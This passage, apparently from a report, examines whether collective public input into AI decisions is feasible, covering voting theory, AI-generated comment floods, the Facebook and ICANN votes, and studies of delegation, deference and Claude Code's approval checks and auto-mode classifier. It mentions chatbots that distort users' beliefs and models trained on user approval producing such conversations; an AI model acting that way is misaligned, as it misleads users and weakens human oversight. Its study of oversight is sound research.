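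High costs may also reflect past choices about what to invest in. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that participation needs infrastructure investment comparable to what let commercial AI grow. A city's first assembly will be expensive if it has to recruit facilitators and write briefing materials from scratch, but shared staff, software and training could make later ones much cheaper. This is a reasonable prediction, though investment would do less to reduce the hours that participants have to spend.

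Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process could realistically take part in training the largest models, which can cost over a billion dollars, so they concentrate on systems that people build on top of them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) is more pessimistic, comparing large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can operate. But the public can still decide whether to allow a technology that it can't operate itself. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened.

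### Whether the public knows enough

Some people would say the Austrian vote illustrates the problem, because most voters knew little about reactors. The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the general argument in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He argued that people can't observe most of what governments deal with, so they respond to simplified pictures of it in their heads. He thought nobody, however well educated, could competently judge every public question. He wanted experts to inform officials, while the public would mostly choose between the people in office and their opponents.

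In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that people put less effort into understanding politics than into a game of bridge. A bad bid hurts the player, whereas one careless vote almost never changes a result. Schumpeter concluded that voters should choose leaders and leave them to govern. Someone making this case today might add that AI knows more than any of those leaders.

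The philosopher John Dewey agreed with much of Lippmann's description but drew a different conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he pointed out that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public no longer know which problems need solving and start to serve their own interests. In the invented city, an engineer knows more about lifts than the tenant does, but the tenant knew that hers failed only on frosty mornings.

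Schumpeter's point about effort applies most strongly to mass votes. A member of a 50-person assembly has a real chance of affecting its recommendation, several days to study the question, and experts to ask. She has much more reason to think carefully than one voter among millions, as long as someone will act on the recommendation.

Defenders of democracy sometimes argue that large groups are wiser than experts. They often cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost always right. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority decision about 92% of the time, less often than the 1,001 voters. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a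 majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions. If everyone reads the same misleading AI summary, for example, the judgement of a thousand people may be no more reliable than one person's. The theorem can sometimes hold under weaker assumptions, but experts could then use it too, by enlarging their panel. It also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and people who want the public to choose an AI system's values often do so because they doubt that a correct answer exists.

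That doubt supports a different argument for asking the public. Engineers can test whether a lift is safe, but not whether repairing it for a frail tenant matters more than fixing ten families' damp bedrooms. Steingrüber and Baum argue that when nobody can show which values are correct, people may instead try to justify a choice politically, by giving those it affects a say. They consider this argument incomplete, because its supporters still have to show that AI systems built around experts' values would illegitimately coerce their users, and that a democratic process would prevent this.

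Mushkani answers the expertise objection by having residents choose the objectives, limits and acceptable risks while experts work out how to meet them. This division is useful, but the two roles can rarely be separated completely. A resident who asks for a "fair" ranking may not know that several definitions of fairness conflict until an expert explains what each would do to her estate. Steingrüber and Baum suggest mixed procedures, such as asking the public which considerations matter and then letting experts add any that are missing.

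Public ignorance is a reason to let somebody else decide only if the alternative is better. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that expert-led and AI-led decisions both promise efficiency, but that AI can make decisions harder to understand and question. An essay from Publix concedes that the public can be slow, fickle and dismissive of science, but says control by company boards and technology elites is worse. The essay makes the right comparison, even if one disagrees with its ranking.

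### Whether a group can agree with itself

As few as three voters can end up in a cycle like the one the housing board had over the lifts, the stairwells and the car park, even if they are well informed and have plenty of time. Suppose three tenants must decide whether their housing system should rank repairs by urgency, cost or waiting time. Amira prefers urgency, then cost, then waiting time; Ben prefers cost, then waiting time, then urgency; and Chloe prefers waiting time, then urgency, then cost. Each option then loses to another by two votes to one.

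Replacing majority voting wouldn't remove the difficulty. By Arrow's theorem, any rule for ranking three or more options must either let one person's ranking decide the result or break at least one of three conditions: consistency, respect for unanimity, and comparing each pair of options on its own. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used results like this to argue that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a vote to reveal. If he is right, the result of a consultation may depend as much on the procedure as on what the public wants.

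The theorem does not show that groups usually get stuck. There are 216 ways for three people to rank three options, and only 12 produce a cycle. Real preferences also tend to have some structure. For example, if the options are a small, medium or large budget, and everyone prefers budgets closer to their own favourite, majority voting cannot produce a cycle.

When a cycle does occur, the group can still choose a winner by relaxing one of the conditions. The AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues discuss uses a ranked voting rule called the Schulze method, which lets a third option affect how two others compare. Most people could accept that more easily than letting one person's ranking always decide the outcome. The group can also grade the options instead of ranking them, although people may not mean the same thing by "excellent" or "good".

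The theorem also gives us no reason to prefer AI. Even a perfectly benevolent system designed to respect the rankings of Amira, Ben and Chloe would face the same circle and need some rule for breaking it. It could avoid the problem by ignoring two of the tenants or substituting its own preferences, but so could a human official. If the tenants hand over the choice, they lose the chance to argue about which rule to use.

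### What participants aren't allowed to know

An assembly needs information to decide well, and whoever has it may refuse to share it. A company may worry that competitors will copy its methods, that criminals will exploit a weakness, or that a frank account of the system's failures will be used against it in court. Governments hide military plans and negotiating positions from their enemies. A tax office that published exactly how its AI detects fraud would help people avoid detection. *AI Narrative Breakdown* quotes an OpenAI message saying that the company would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

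People can often set rules for a system without knowing its confidential details. To decide whether the police may use face recognition at protests, residents need to know what the system is for, how often it makes mistakes and who has access to the results, but they don't need its source code. Mushkani wants cities to publish a system's intended uses, forbidden uses and known limitations, and to write audit rights into their contracts with suppliers. Where the law or the technology prevents disclosure, independent reviewers could check the claims instead. A small group of citizens could also promise confidentiality, as jurors sometimes do.

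Under these arrangements, the other residents have to trust reviewers who can't tell them everything, and the organisation with the secret usually has some control over what the reviewers see. It is also tempted to classify anything embarrassing as sensitive. The legitimate need to keep particular facts from the public is therefore a poor reason to let the organisation alone decide which facts those are.

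### The decisions that remain

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. By this standard, most decisions don't need collective input, and the objections about cost would be fair against a proposal to vote on every setting of every AI system. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it on the basis of sceptical arguments that only seem plausible.

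The harder cases are important decisions that are urgent, secret and unlike anything the rules anticipated. For example, an AI system defending a power grid might detect an intruder and propose cutting off power to half a city to stop the attack from spreading. The operators would have no time to consult the public, and announcing the problem would warn the intruder. Collective input really is infeasible at that moment. The public could decide beforehand who may give such an order and demand an explanation the next day, but neither would undo the harm from the outage. If AI makes emergencies like this more common, people will have less influence over important events even if nobody wants to exclude them.

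The housing office, by contrast, made one decision a year about twelve estates, with no competitors and no secrets to protect. If its 6,000 comments averaged 100 words, one official could have read them all in 42 hours.

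## How collective input comes to seem infeasible

The housing office had no practical need to close its consultation, but by the fourth year hardly anyone was writing in, so closing it looked reasonable. Some researchers think collective input comes to seem infeasible in real institutions in a similar way, partly because of what those institutions did earlier. They also think the institutions and their AI suppliers often find it easier to work without that input.

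Collective input could come to seem infeasible in at least five ways, without anyone planning it. AI can make an ordinary consultation seem slow, and AI-written text can swamp it. Institutions can record what people say without letting it affect the decision, and skills can fade when nobody uses them. Officials can also take a low turnout as proof that there is no point in asking. An official who buys a faster system, adds a form to keep out spam or reports a poor turnout may sincerely want more participation.

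### When six weeks becomes a long time

Suppose a planning department spends eight weeks analysing a proposal and then six weeks consulting residents, so consultation takes up 43% of the total time. The department then buys an AI system that does the analysis in an hour. Decisions now take about six weeks, and consultation accounts for almost all of that time. The consultation takes no longer than it did before, but anyone who wants to speed up decisions further will have to shorten it.

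In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo describes a loop that could begin with AI systems that select which problems officials hear about. Because these systems favour whatever attracts attention, sudden and upsetting events crowd out slower, larger dangers, and officials feel pressure to respond quickly and visibly. Deliberation starts to look like a delay, so they skip it. With less practice, they become worse at judging the AI's recommendations, which gives them a reason to delegate more. An official who says ten years later that human deliberation is slow and clumsy may be right, even if it worked well when the loop began.

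Sahoo adds that an AI system's decision may seem fairer than an official's because the system follows a stated objective while the official uses her own judgement. People may trust the system most in fields where its decisions are too complex for anyone to check.

The loop is conjecture. Sahoo sets it around 2049 and doesn't identify any institution that has been through it. One warning sign he proposes is a widening "latency gap", the time people take to decide divided by the time AI takes to make a recommendation. In the planning department, the gap is about 1,000 to one. If next year's system took a minute instead of an hour, the gap would be sixty times wider, but residents would have as much influence as before. A widening gap shows that AI is getting faster, and we need other evidence to tell whether people are losing influence.

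It is more useful to ask where a deadline comes from. Donated kidneys and faster rivals impose real deadlines, but the planning department's six weeks seem long only because the analysis takes an hour.

### More comments than anyone can read

The effort of writing to a government agency has helped keep the number of submissions within what its staff can handle. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI removes this limit. Any campaign can gain attention by sending more comments, but when every campaign does so, the agency slows down for everyone. Agencies are often legally required to process what they receive, so they may cope by demanding more complicated forms or charging for faster handling, which favours people with money and time.

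In the paper's example of an overwhelmed office, activists sent local election offices so many public records requests after the 2020 US election that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections. That example did not involve AI, and earlier software could also produce floods of submissions. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments when it consulted on its internet rules in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

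Language models make fake comments harder to spot because they can word each one differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and the people Weiss tested did no better than chance at telling them from human ones.

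Online surveys are also vulnerable to fake responses. The political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch bots and inattentive people, and each survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The study doesn't show that anyone has done this to a real poll. But an organisation that stops trusting its surveys may be tempted to drop them or have AI simulate the public instead.

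Filters help less than we might expect, because a campaign can make up for removed comments by sending more. Suppose 2,000 residents comment on a plan and a campaign adds 8,000 AI-written comments. A filter that removes 95% of the AI comments and wrongly removes 10% of the residents' leaves 1,800 from residents and 400 from AI. If the campaign sends 80,000 instead, which costs it very little, 4,000 get through, more than twice the number from residents. A stricter filter would remove more of the AI comments, but also more of the residents'.

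Checking everyone's identity would stop one person from posing as thousands, but it wouldn't solve another problem, which Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues raise in a later draft of *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. An official might once have taken a careful three-page letter as a sign that its writer knew or cared a lot about the subject. When everybody can get AI to write such a letter, she can no longer tell from the prose who put in the effort.

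Large numbers of comments can be more manageable than they sound. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of a US air-quality standard that took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 comments. If the comments averaged 100 words, one person would need more than two years to read them, but a team of thirty could do it in about a month. Some submissions were presumably much longer, but reading alone probably doesn't explain the three years. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies process comments and help courts and the public check what the agencies did with them. An AI system that processed comments would also have considerable control over which issues agencies consider.

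Floods of comments are therefore well documented, and so is AI's ability to produce convincing ones. Agencies may plausibly respond by shutting people out, but this is less certain. Flooding also works only where anyone can submit a comment. A council that mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses and meets the people who accept doesn't have this problem, so a flood is a better reason to change how people are consulted than to stop consulting them.

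### Comments that end up in a file

Institutions can also read every comment, record it and carry on as planned. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call this the legibility trap. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it decides in advance what to record, such as attendance, the number of meetings and the themes that came up. A request to store data more securely fits one of the themes, but a demand not to build the system may not fit anywhere, because the consultation assumes that the system will exist.

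Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents from three American cases. They looked at whom each document quoted or described, how it characterised those people's contributions, and what it left out that community groups had said elsewhere.

Since 2016, an algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored the risk to a child when someone reports suspected maltreatment. The county said that community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. The outside participants named in an evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows affected families taking part. Some families interviewed by other researchers had objected that the system treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection as feedback on the design.

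Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without consulting the public or getting the city council's approval. Opponents organised for years and testified at council hearings. One of them, Tawana Petty, objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. In 2020 the council extended the contract anyway, and one member explained victims of crime wanted every available tool. The following year the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. The police can still bypass it in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

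The evidence from Allegheny is stronger than that from Detroit. The Allegheny documents list who took part, so the families' absence is easy to see. In Detroit, the council may have understood Petty and disagreed. People can have influence and still lose a vote, and we can't tell from the public record whether better arguments or a larger crowd would have changed the outcome. Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases to show different versions of the problem, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common it is. They cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, which found that most projects consulted people without giving them any power to decide.

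The third case, Oakland in California, shows that an institution can partly avoid the trap. The city council must approve any new surveillance technology, and must first consider advice from a privacy commission independent of the police. But a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission consisted of nine volunteers, with no full-time staff to follow up on its requests.

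For the legibility trap to make collective input look infeasible, people also have to give up. As evidence that they do, Pandey and Saxena cite Petty's statement that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. This is plausible, but it is one person's statement, and Petty was still criticising the details of the ordinance in 2021. Pandey and Saxena did not measure whether attendance at hearings fell. They have documented that institutions record input without acting on it, but the idea that this drives people away is still conjecture.

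### Skills that nobody practises

A council that stops consulting people no longer needs facilitators, address lists or staff who can summarise an argument fairly. Residents get out of the habit of taking part. If the council tries again ten years later, it will probably do it badly, and the poor result will seem to confirm that consultation doesn't work.

Sahoo expresses this decay as an equation for an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

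next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17% of its capacity each year, leaving 39% after five years and 6% after fifteen. Sahoo estimates that it would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, because rebuilding the lost expertise would then cost more than any budget-conscious institution would pay. Other plausible rates give estimates from 8 to 50 years. In the model, requiring the institution to let people contest decisions delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

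This result comes mostly from the assumptions. Nothing in the equation can make capacity grow, so an institution can at best keep the capacity it has by delegating nothing. Real institutions hire and train people, and some get better at things they used to do badly. The model leaves this out, so we can't use it to judge whether decline is inevitable.

The supporting data are also weak. One of the papers Sahoo cites for skills fading by 10–20% a month is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As a historical test, he reports that the US federal government spent $150 billion on prevention in 2007, about 86% of the total. Federal spending that year was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion would have been less than 6%.

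There is better evidence that people's judgement is worth keeping. Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis of Allegheny County's child-protection system, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers who used it reduced the disparity to 9% by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the algorithm's limitations. If the county let the algorithm decide alone, it would lose this correction immediately, and the workers might gradually lose the ability to make it. There is no comparable evidence of a whole institution losing its ability to consult the public because it relied on AI.

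### Facebook's user votes

Low turnout is persuasive evidence against asking people, because it seems to come from the people themselves. But turnout also depends on the rules, as Facebook's experience shows.

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook held three user votes on changes to the documents that governed users' rights and its use of their data. Under the terms that Consumer Watchdog quoted in 2012, a proposed change went to a vote only if more than 7,000 users posted a substantive comment on it. The result was binding only if more than 30% of all active users took part.

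| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Voters who backed Facebook's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 200 million | over 600,000 | 0.3% | about 75% |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 13% |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 12% |

None of the three votes came close to the 30% threshold, and Facebook got the documents it wanted each time. In 2009, when most voters supported the new documents, Facebook said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012, when most voters wanted to keep the existing documents, Facebook applied the threshold, treated the result as advisory and adopted its own proposal, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. It did the same in December,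 when the proposal included ending the votes.

*Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012) gave Facebook's official reasons for ending the votes: the company had grown to over a billion users, it was now publicly traded and accountable to regulators, and the 7,000-comment trigger encouraged users to post many comments instead of good ones. *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues* (Ortutay, 2012) gives some support to the last complaint, reporting that users tended to post objections of one or two words. Turnout was not among the official reasons, but the company had previously said that it was looking for alternatives because so few people voted (DW, *Facebook in the firing line*). *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), which announced the final result, stressed that less than 1% of users had taken part despite emails, notices in their news feeds and wide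 press coverage.

The 30% threshold explains a lot of this. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that Facebook's growth made it easier to trigger a vote but harder to make one binding. By December 2012, a binding result needed about 300 million votes in a week, more than twice as many as Americans had cast in the presidential election a month earlier. Facebook had said in 2009 that it would consider lowering the threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but had not done so three years later. Researchers had already called the first vote "democracy theatre", as ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported. A user who understood the rules had little reason to read two long legal documents and vote.

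Many users may not have cared, or may not have noticed the emails. Turnout rose between June and December 2012 even though users had just seen the company overrule a large majority, so discouragement can't fully explain why so few voted. The votes had no effect, but Facebook did clarify parts of its December proposal in response to comments.

The low turnout made the votes a poor guide to what most users wanted, because people who object to a change are more likely to vote on it. But Facebook could have learned much more from a random sample of 1,000 users than from 668,872 volunteers. The votes showed that a billion people wouldn't meet a 30% turnout threshold, but gave the company very little evidence about whether it could consult them in other ways.

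### ICANN's election

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. In October 2000 it let internet users elect five of its directors online, one for each region of the world. The Carter Center (2000), which observed the election, reported that 158,000 people registered. About 76,000 of them became eligible to vote by activating their membership with a code that ICANN sent by post. Of these, 34,035 (45%) voted, far more than the 10,000 to 20,000 ICANN had planned for. The observers found the election reasonably free, open and competitive. However, ICANN's overloaded server prevented an unknown number of people, possibly thousands, from registering, and the codes were slow to reach countries with unreliable post.

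In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called for an end to public elections for its board, which he described as "fatally flawed". He argued that nobody could verify the voters' identities, that a small group could capture the result, and that three years of argument about elections had used up money and staff time that ICANN needed for its technical work. He thought governments had a better claim to represent the public than "a few thousands of self-selected voters", although more than 34,000 people had voted.

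The board agreed the following month by 14 votes to 1, with two abstentions. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) record its concerns about the "fairness, representativeness, validity and affordability" of global online elections. One director suggested returning to the question in several years, but ICANN has not held another such election.

Some of these objections were well founded. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) lists 38,246 members in Asia and the Pacific but only 315 in Africa, and each region elected one director. An employer that registered a few hundred staff could have decided the African seat. Karl Auerbach, who won the North American seat, accepted in a 2019 email quoted by Gaetano (2019) that there was probably some truth in claims that large companies in Asia had encouraged employees to vote. He still thought the system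 had worked and that ICANN could have fixed the registration problems in later rounds.

The board may also have disliked the election result. According to *ICANN Names Names*, Auerbach had campaigned against ICANN's management and accused it of colluding with special interests. A member of a German hackers' club won the European seat. At the March meeting, the directors voted 12 to 5 against requiring some way of choosing successors to the elected members. Auerbach complained that the elected directors would lose their seats. None of this proves that the board acted to remove its critics, and the other three elected directors, whom ICANN had nominated, would lose their seats too.

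Outside researchers disagreed about what the election had shown. Klein (2001), in *The feasibility of global democracy*, thought it had worked well enough to justify spending money on improving it. *The End of the Experiment*, a later review of over 100,000 public comments, concluded that ICANN had never been the right place to try out global democracy. But it also found that the board had mostly followed its professional staff and the powerful organisations within ICANN, and that an ordinary user would have struggled to know how to take part. Long before anyone used AI to run them, ICANN's consultations seem to have had the problem that Pandey and Saxena describe.

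The 45% turnout also depends on counting only ICANN's activated members. As a share of the roughly 400 million people then online, turnout was less than 0.01%, even lower than in Facebook's votes. People who wanted to defend or end the election could each quote the figure that suited them, but we can't infer from either figure whether a better-run election would have worked.

### Telling a real obstacle from a produced one

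An institution can test whether its own procedure is causing an obstacle by changing the procedure and trying again with the same public. The obstacle should shrink if the procedure caused it and remain otherwise. ICANN could have held a second election with working registration and some check on identity, and Facebook could have tried a threshold of 1%.

The hypothetical housing office manages twelve estates, so it could run a better test. It could choose six at random and promise their residents that it will either fix each fault they report or explain in writing why it won't. On the other six, it would accept comments as before. If comments recovered only on the first six, residents had probably stopped commenting because it made no difference.

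If comments didn't recover anywhere, residents might be content, or they might not believe the promise. The office could visit 100 randomly chosen flats and ask whether anything needs repair. If 40 tenants showed the visitor a fault they had never reported, the office could rule out contentment. It would then have to keep its promise for a year or two before it could learn much from residents' silence.

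When a full trial isn't possible, outsiders can check whether an institution applies its objection consistently. Facebook set aside its 30% threshold when voters agreed with the company and enforced it when they didn't. If a council says 40 comments are too few to justify a change, we can ask whether it has ever made a change after receiving 40 comments in favour.

An obstacle that an institution created can still be real by the time anyone tests it, and the test does not show who is to blame. If the housing office no longer has clerks who can handle the comments, it would have to train new ones before a trial could show whether residents still had anything to say.

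## Evidence on whether people keep control once AI use is routine

A trial on the twelve estates would show directly whether residents still influenced the housing office. Researchers have mostly measured how people behave when an AI system advises them or asks for their approval, which is easier to study but can be interpreted in several ways.

People delegate when they give an AI system a task, and they defer when they accept its judgement in place of their own. They have lost influence only if the outcome no longer depends on what they want. If a tenant has a chatbot write her letter to the housing office, she has delegated the writing. If she also lets it choose which fault to complain about, she has deferred to it. She has lost influence if the office would make the same repairs whatever she wrote.

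### What people hand over to chatbots

Delegation is already common. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, in more than half of which people delegated tasks with significant consequences. Renascence's *AI Task Delegation* (2026) describes a survey in which 20% of employed Americans said they gave at least one work task to AI instead of a colleague, usually with little or no editing of the result. Some of them were probably deferring as well, since a person who doesn't edit a draft may not have judged it. The colleagues who would otherwise have done the work may also have lost a little implicit influence.

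*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, studied whether such conversations leave people less able to run their own lives. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on whether Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, make her moral judgements for her, or take over actions that ought to express her own values.

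Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but under 1% of those about software.

These ratings measure only the potential for harm. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for users who acted on false beliefs or regretted what they had done, such as people who sent messages that Claude had written and later said "it wasn't me". They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

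The study doesn't count deference as disempowerment. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice can still be acting on their own values, as can a patient who follows a doctor's advice. The study therefore documents a lot of delegation, some deference, and a small number of people whom the advice seems to have harmed.

It says much less about influence over collective decisions, though one of its hypothetical examples is relevant. Someone who wants to save a forest but has little time asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her view. Officials could then read every comment carefully and still not learn what she wanted.

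Two of the findings support the view that the problem will grow. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models on user approval may be training them to produce more such conversations. Among conversations that users rated, these also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

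### When the advice is wrong

It is hard to tell from usage data whether people follow an AI's advice out of deference or good sense, because much of the advice is right. Researchers can distinguish the two in experiments by making the AI give wrong advice on purpose.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and a wrong one on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

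This is clear evidence that participants deferred to the chatbot, but they weren't foolish to do so. If those two effects stayed the same, using the chatbot would raise a person's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, and current AI models do far better than that on most questions. However, people who defer because the advice is usually good have no way of noticing when it isn't, and access to the chatbot also made participants more confident.

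Unlike puzzles, many collective decisions depend on what people value rather than on a correct answer. The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues comes closer to such decisions. Experts in the trial usually adopted a preference that had been randomly assigned to an AI agent, so they can't have adopted it merely because it was the better choice. Of the experiments discussed here, this trial gives the best evidence of lost influence, because the outcome followed the agent's preference more than the expert's. However, the experts could have refused, and an expert who doesn't much care which of two reasonable methods she uses gives up little by accepting the agent's.

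People who do the same job with the same tool also differ in how much they defer to it. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) watched 244 consultants use GPT-4 on a business problem and analysed nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it. Some consultants, whom the researchers called "cyborgs", worked with the model throughout, while "centaurs" kept parts of the problem for themselves. Roughly a quarter were "self-automators", who handed over the whole task and did little with the result, yet they too would have met an employer's requirement to have a human in the loop.

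### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent acts as well as advises, so its user has to decide how closely to watch it. The best data on this choice come from Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before each action, unless the user had told it not to.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely than new users to let the agent run without any approvals, but also interrupted it more often while it worked. Anthropic concluded that users keep supervising the agent as they gain experience, but shift from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

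Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported much less reassuring results about the approvals themselves. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The table shows both sets of results.

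| What people did | At first | After long use |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run a whole session without approvals | about 20% of sessions | over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 5% of turns | about 9% of turns |
| Refused a planted dangerous command | about 17% | about 5% |

"Long use" means hundreds of sessions in the first two rows and 50 or more requests within a single session in the last row.

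The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. A user who is asked to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, so she may intervene as often as an expert does. The experienced users are also an unusual group. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it came out in February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who found the agent hard to control may have stopped using it long before reaching that point.

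In the experiment, many people approved planted commands they should have rejected, which shows deference, or perhaps just inattention. This is stronger evidence than the 97% approval rate in ordinary use, where most commands are safe. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because more than four in five people missed the planted command early in a session. However, the testers had no code of their own at risk, and some might have been more careful at work.

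Elsewhere, users often push back. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes before it starts work. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution decisions to Claude. These users delegated the steps but kept their influence over the aim, much as residents would if they wrote a rule for urgent repairs and let a system apply it.

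Anthropic responded to the experiment by replacing most of the approvals with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and missed six that a tester had caught. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. The company has a commercial interest in the change, and says business customers' teams finish about 25% more pieces of work in auto mode. But the gap between the classifier's 89% and the testers' 13.6% is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

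The automated check protects users better than the human one, which had become mostly a formality. But it also moves a decision that each user used to make, however carelessly, to a system that one company designs and can change for everybody. Users can still add their own prohibitions or switch back to manual approval. They have lost little influence so far, but their influence now depends more on Anthropic continuing to offer those choices.

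### Companies where people supervise

Outside software, researchers know more about how jobs are changing than about who decides what. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the research team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises a study whose main finding was that workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The study found no consistent pattern in how this changed the skills they needed. The shift to supervision is evidence of delegation, but it doesn't show whether the new supervisors overrule the systems when they should. A nurse who used to schedule appointments and now checks an AI's schedule could have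 more influence over the ward than before, or almost none.

Armstrong and Shah found early evidence of "mental offloading", in which people complete a task with AI but don't retain what they would have learned by doing it themselves. They also describe a temptation to submit impressive-looking work that hides errors or a lack of understanding. They suggest that employers should plant errors at random and reward workers for vigilance.

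People may lose some of the skills they need to supervise AI once they use it routinely. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

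The study was observational, so the drop may have had other causes, such as differences between the two groups of patients. If AI did cause it, the doctors had become less able to work without the AI and to notice when it missed something. They kept their influence, because they could still disregard the AI, but doing so would have helped patients less.

### The company that delegates its own research

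In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

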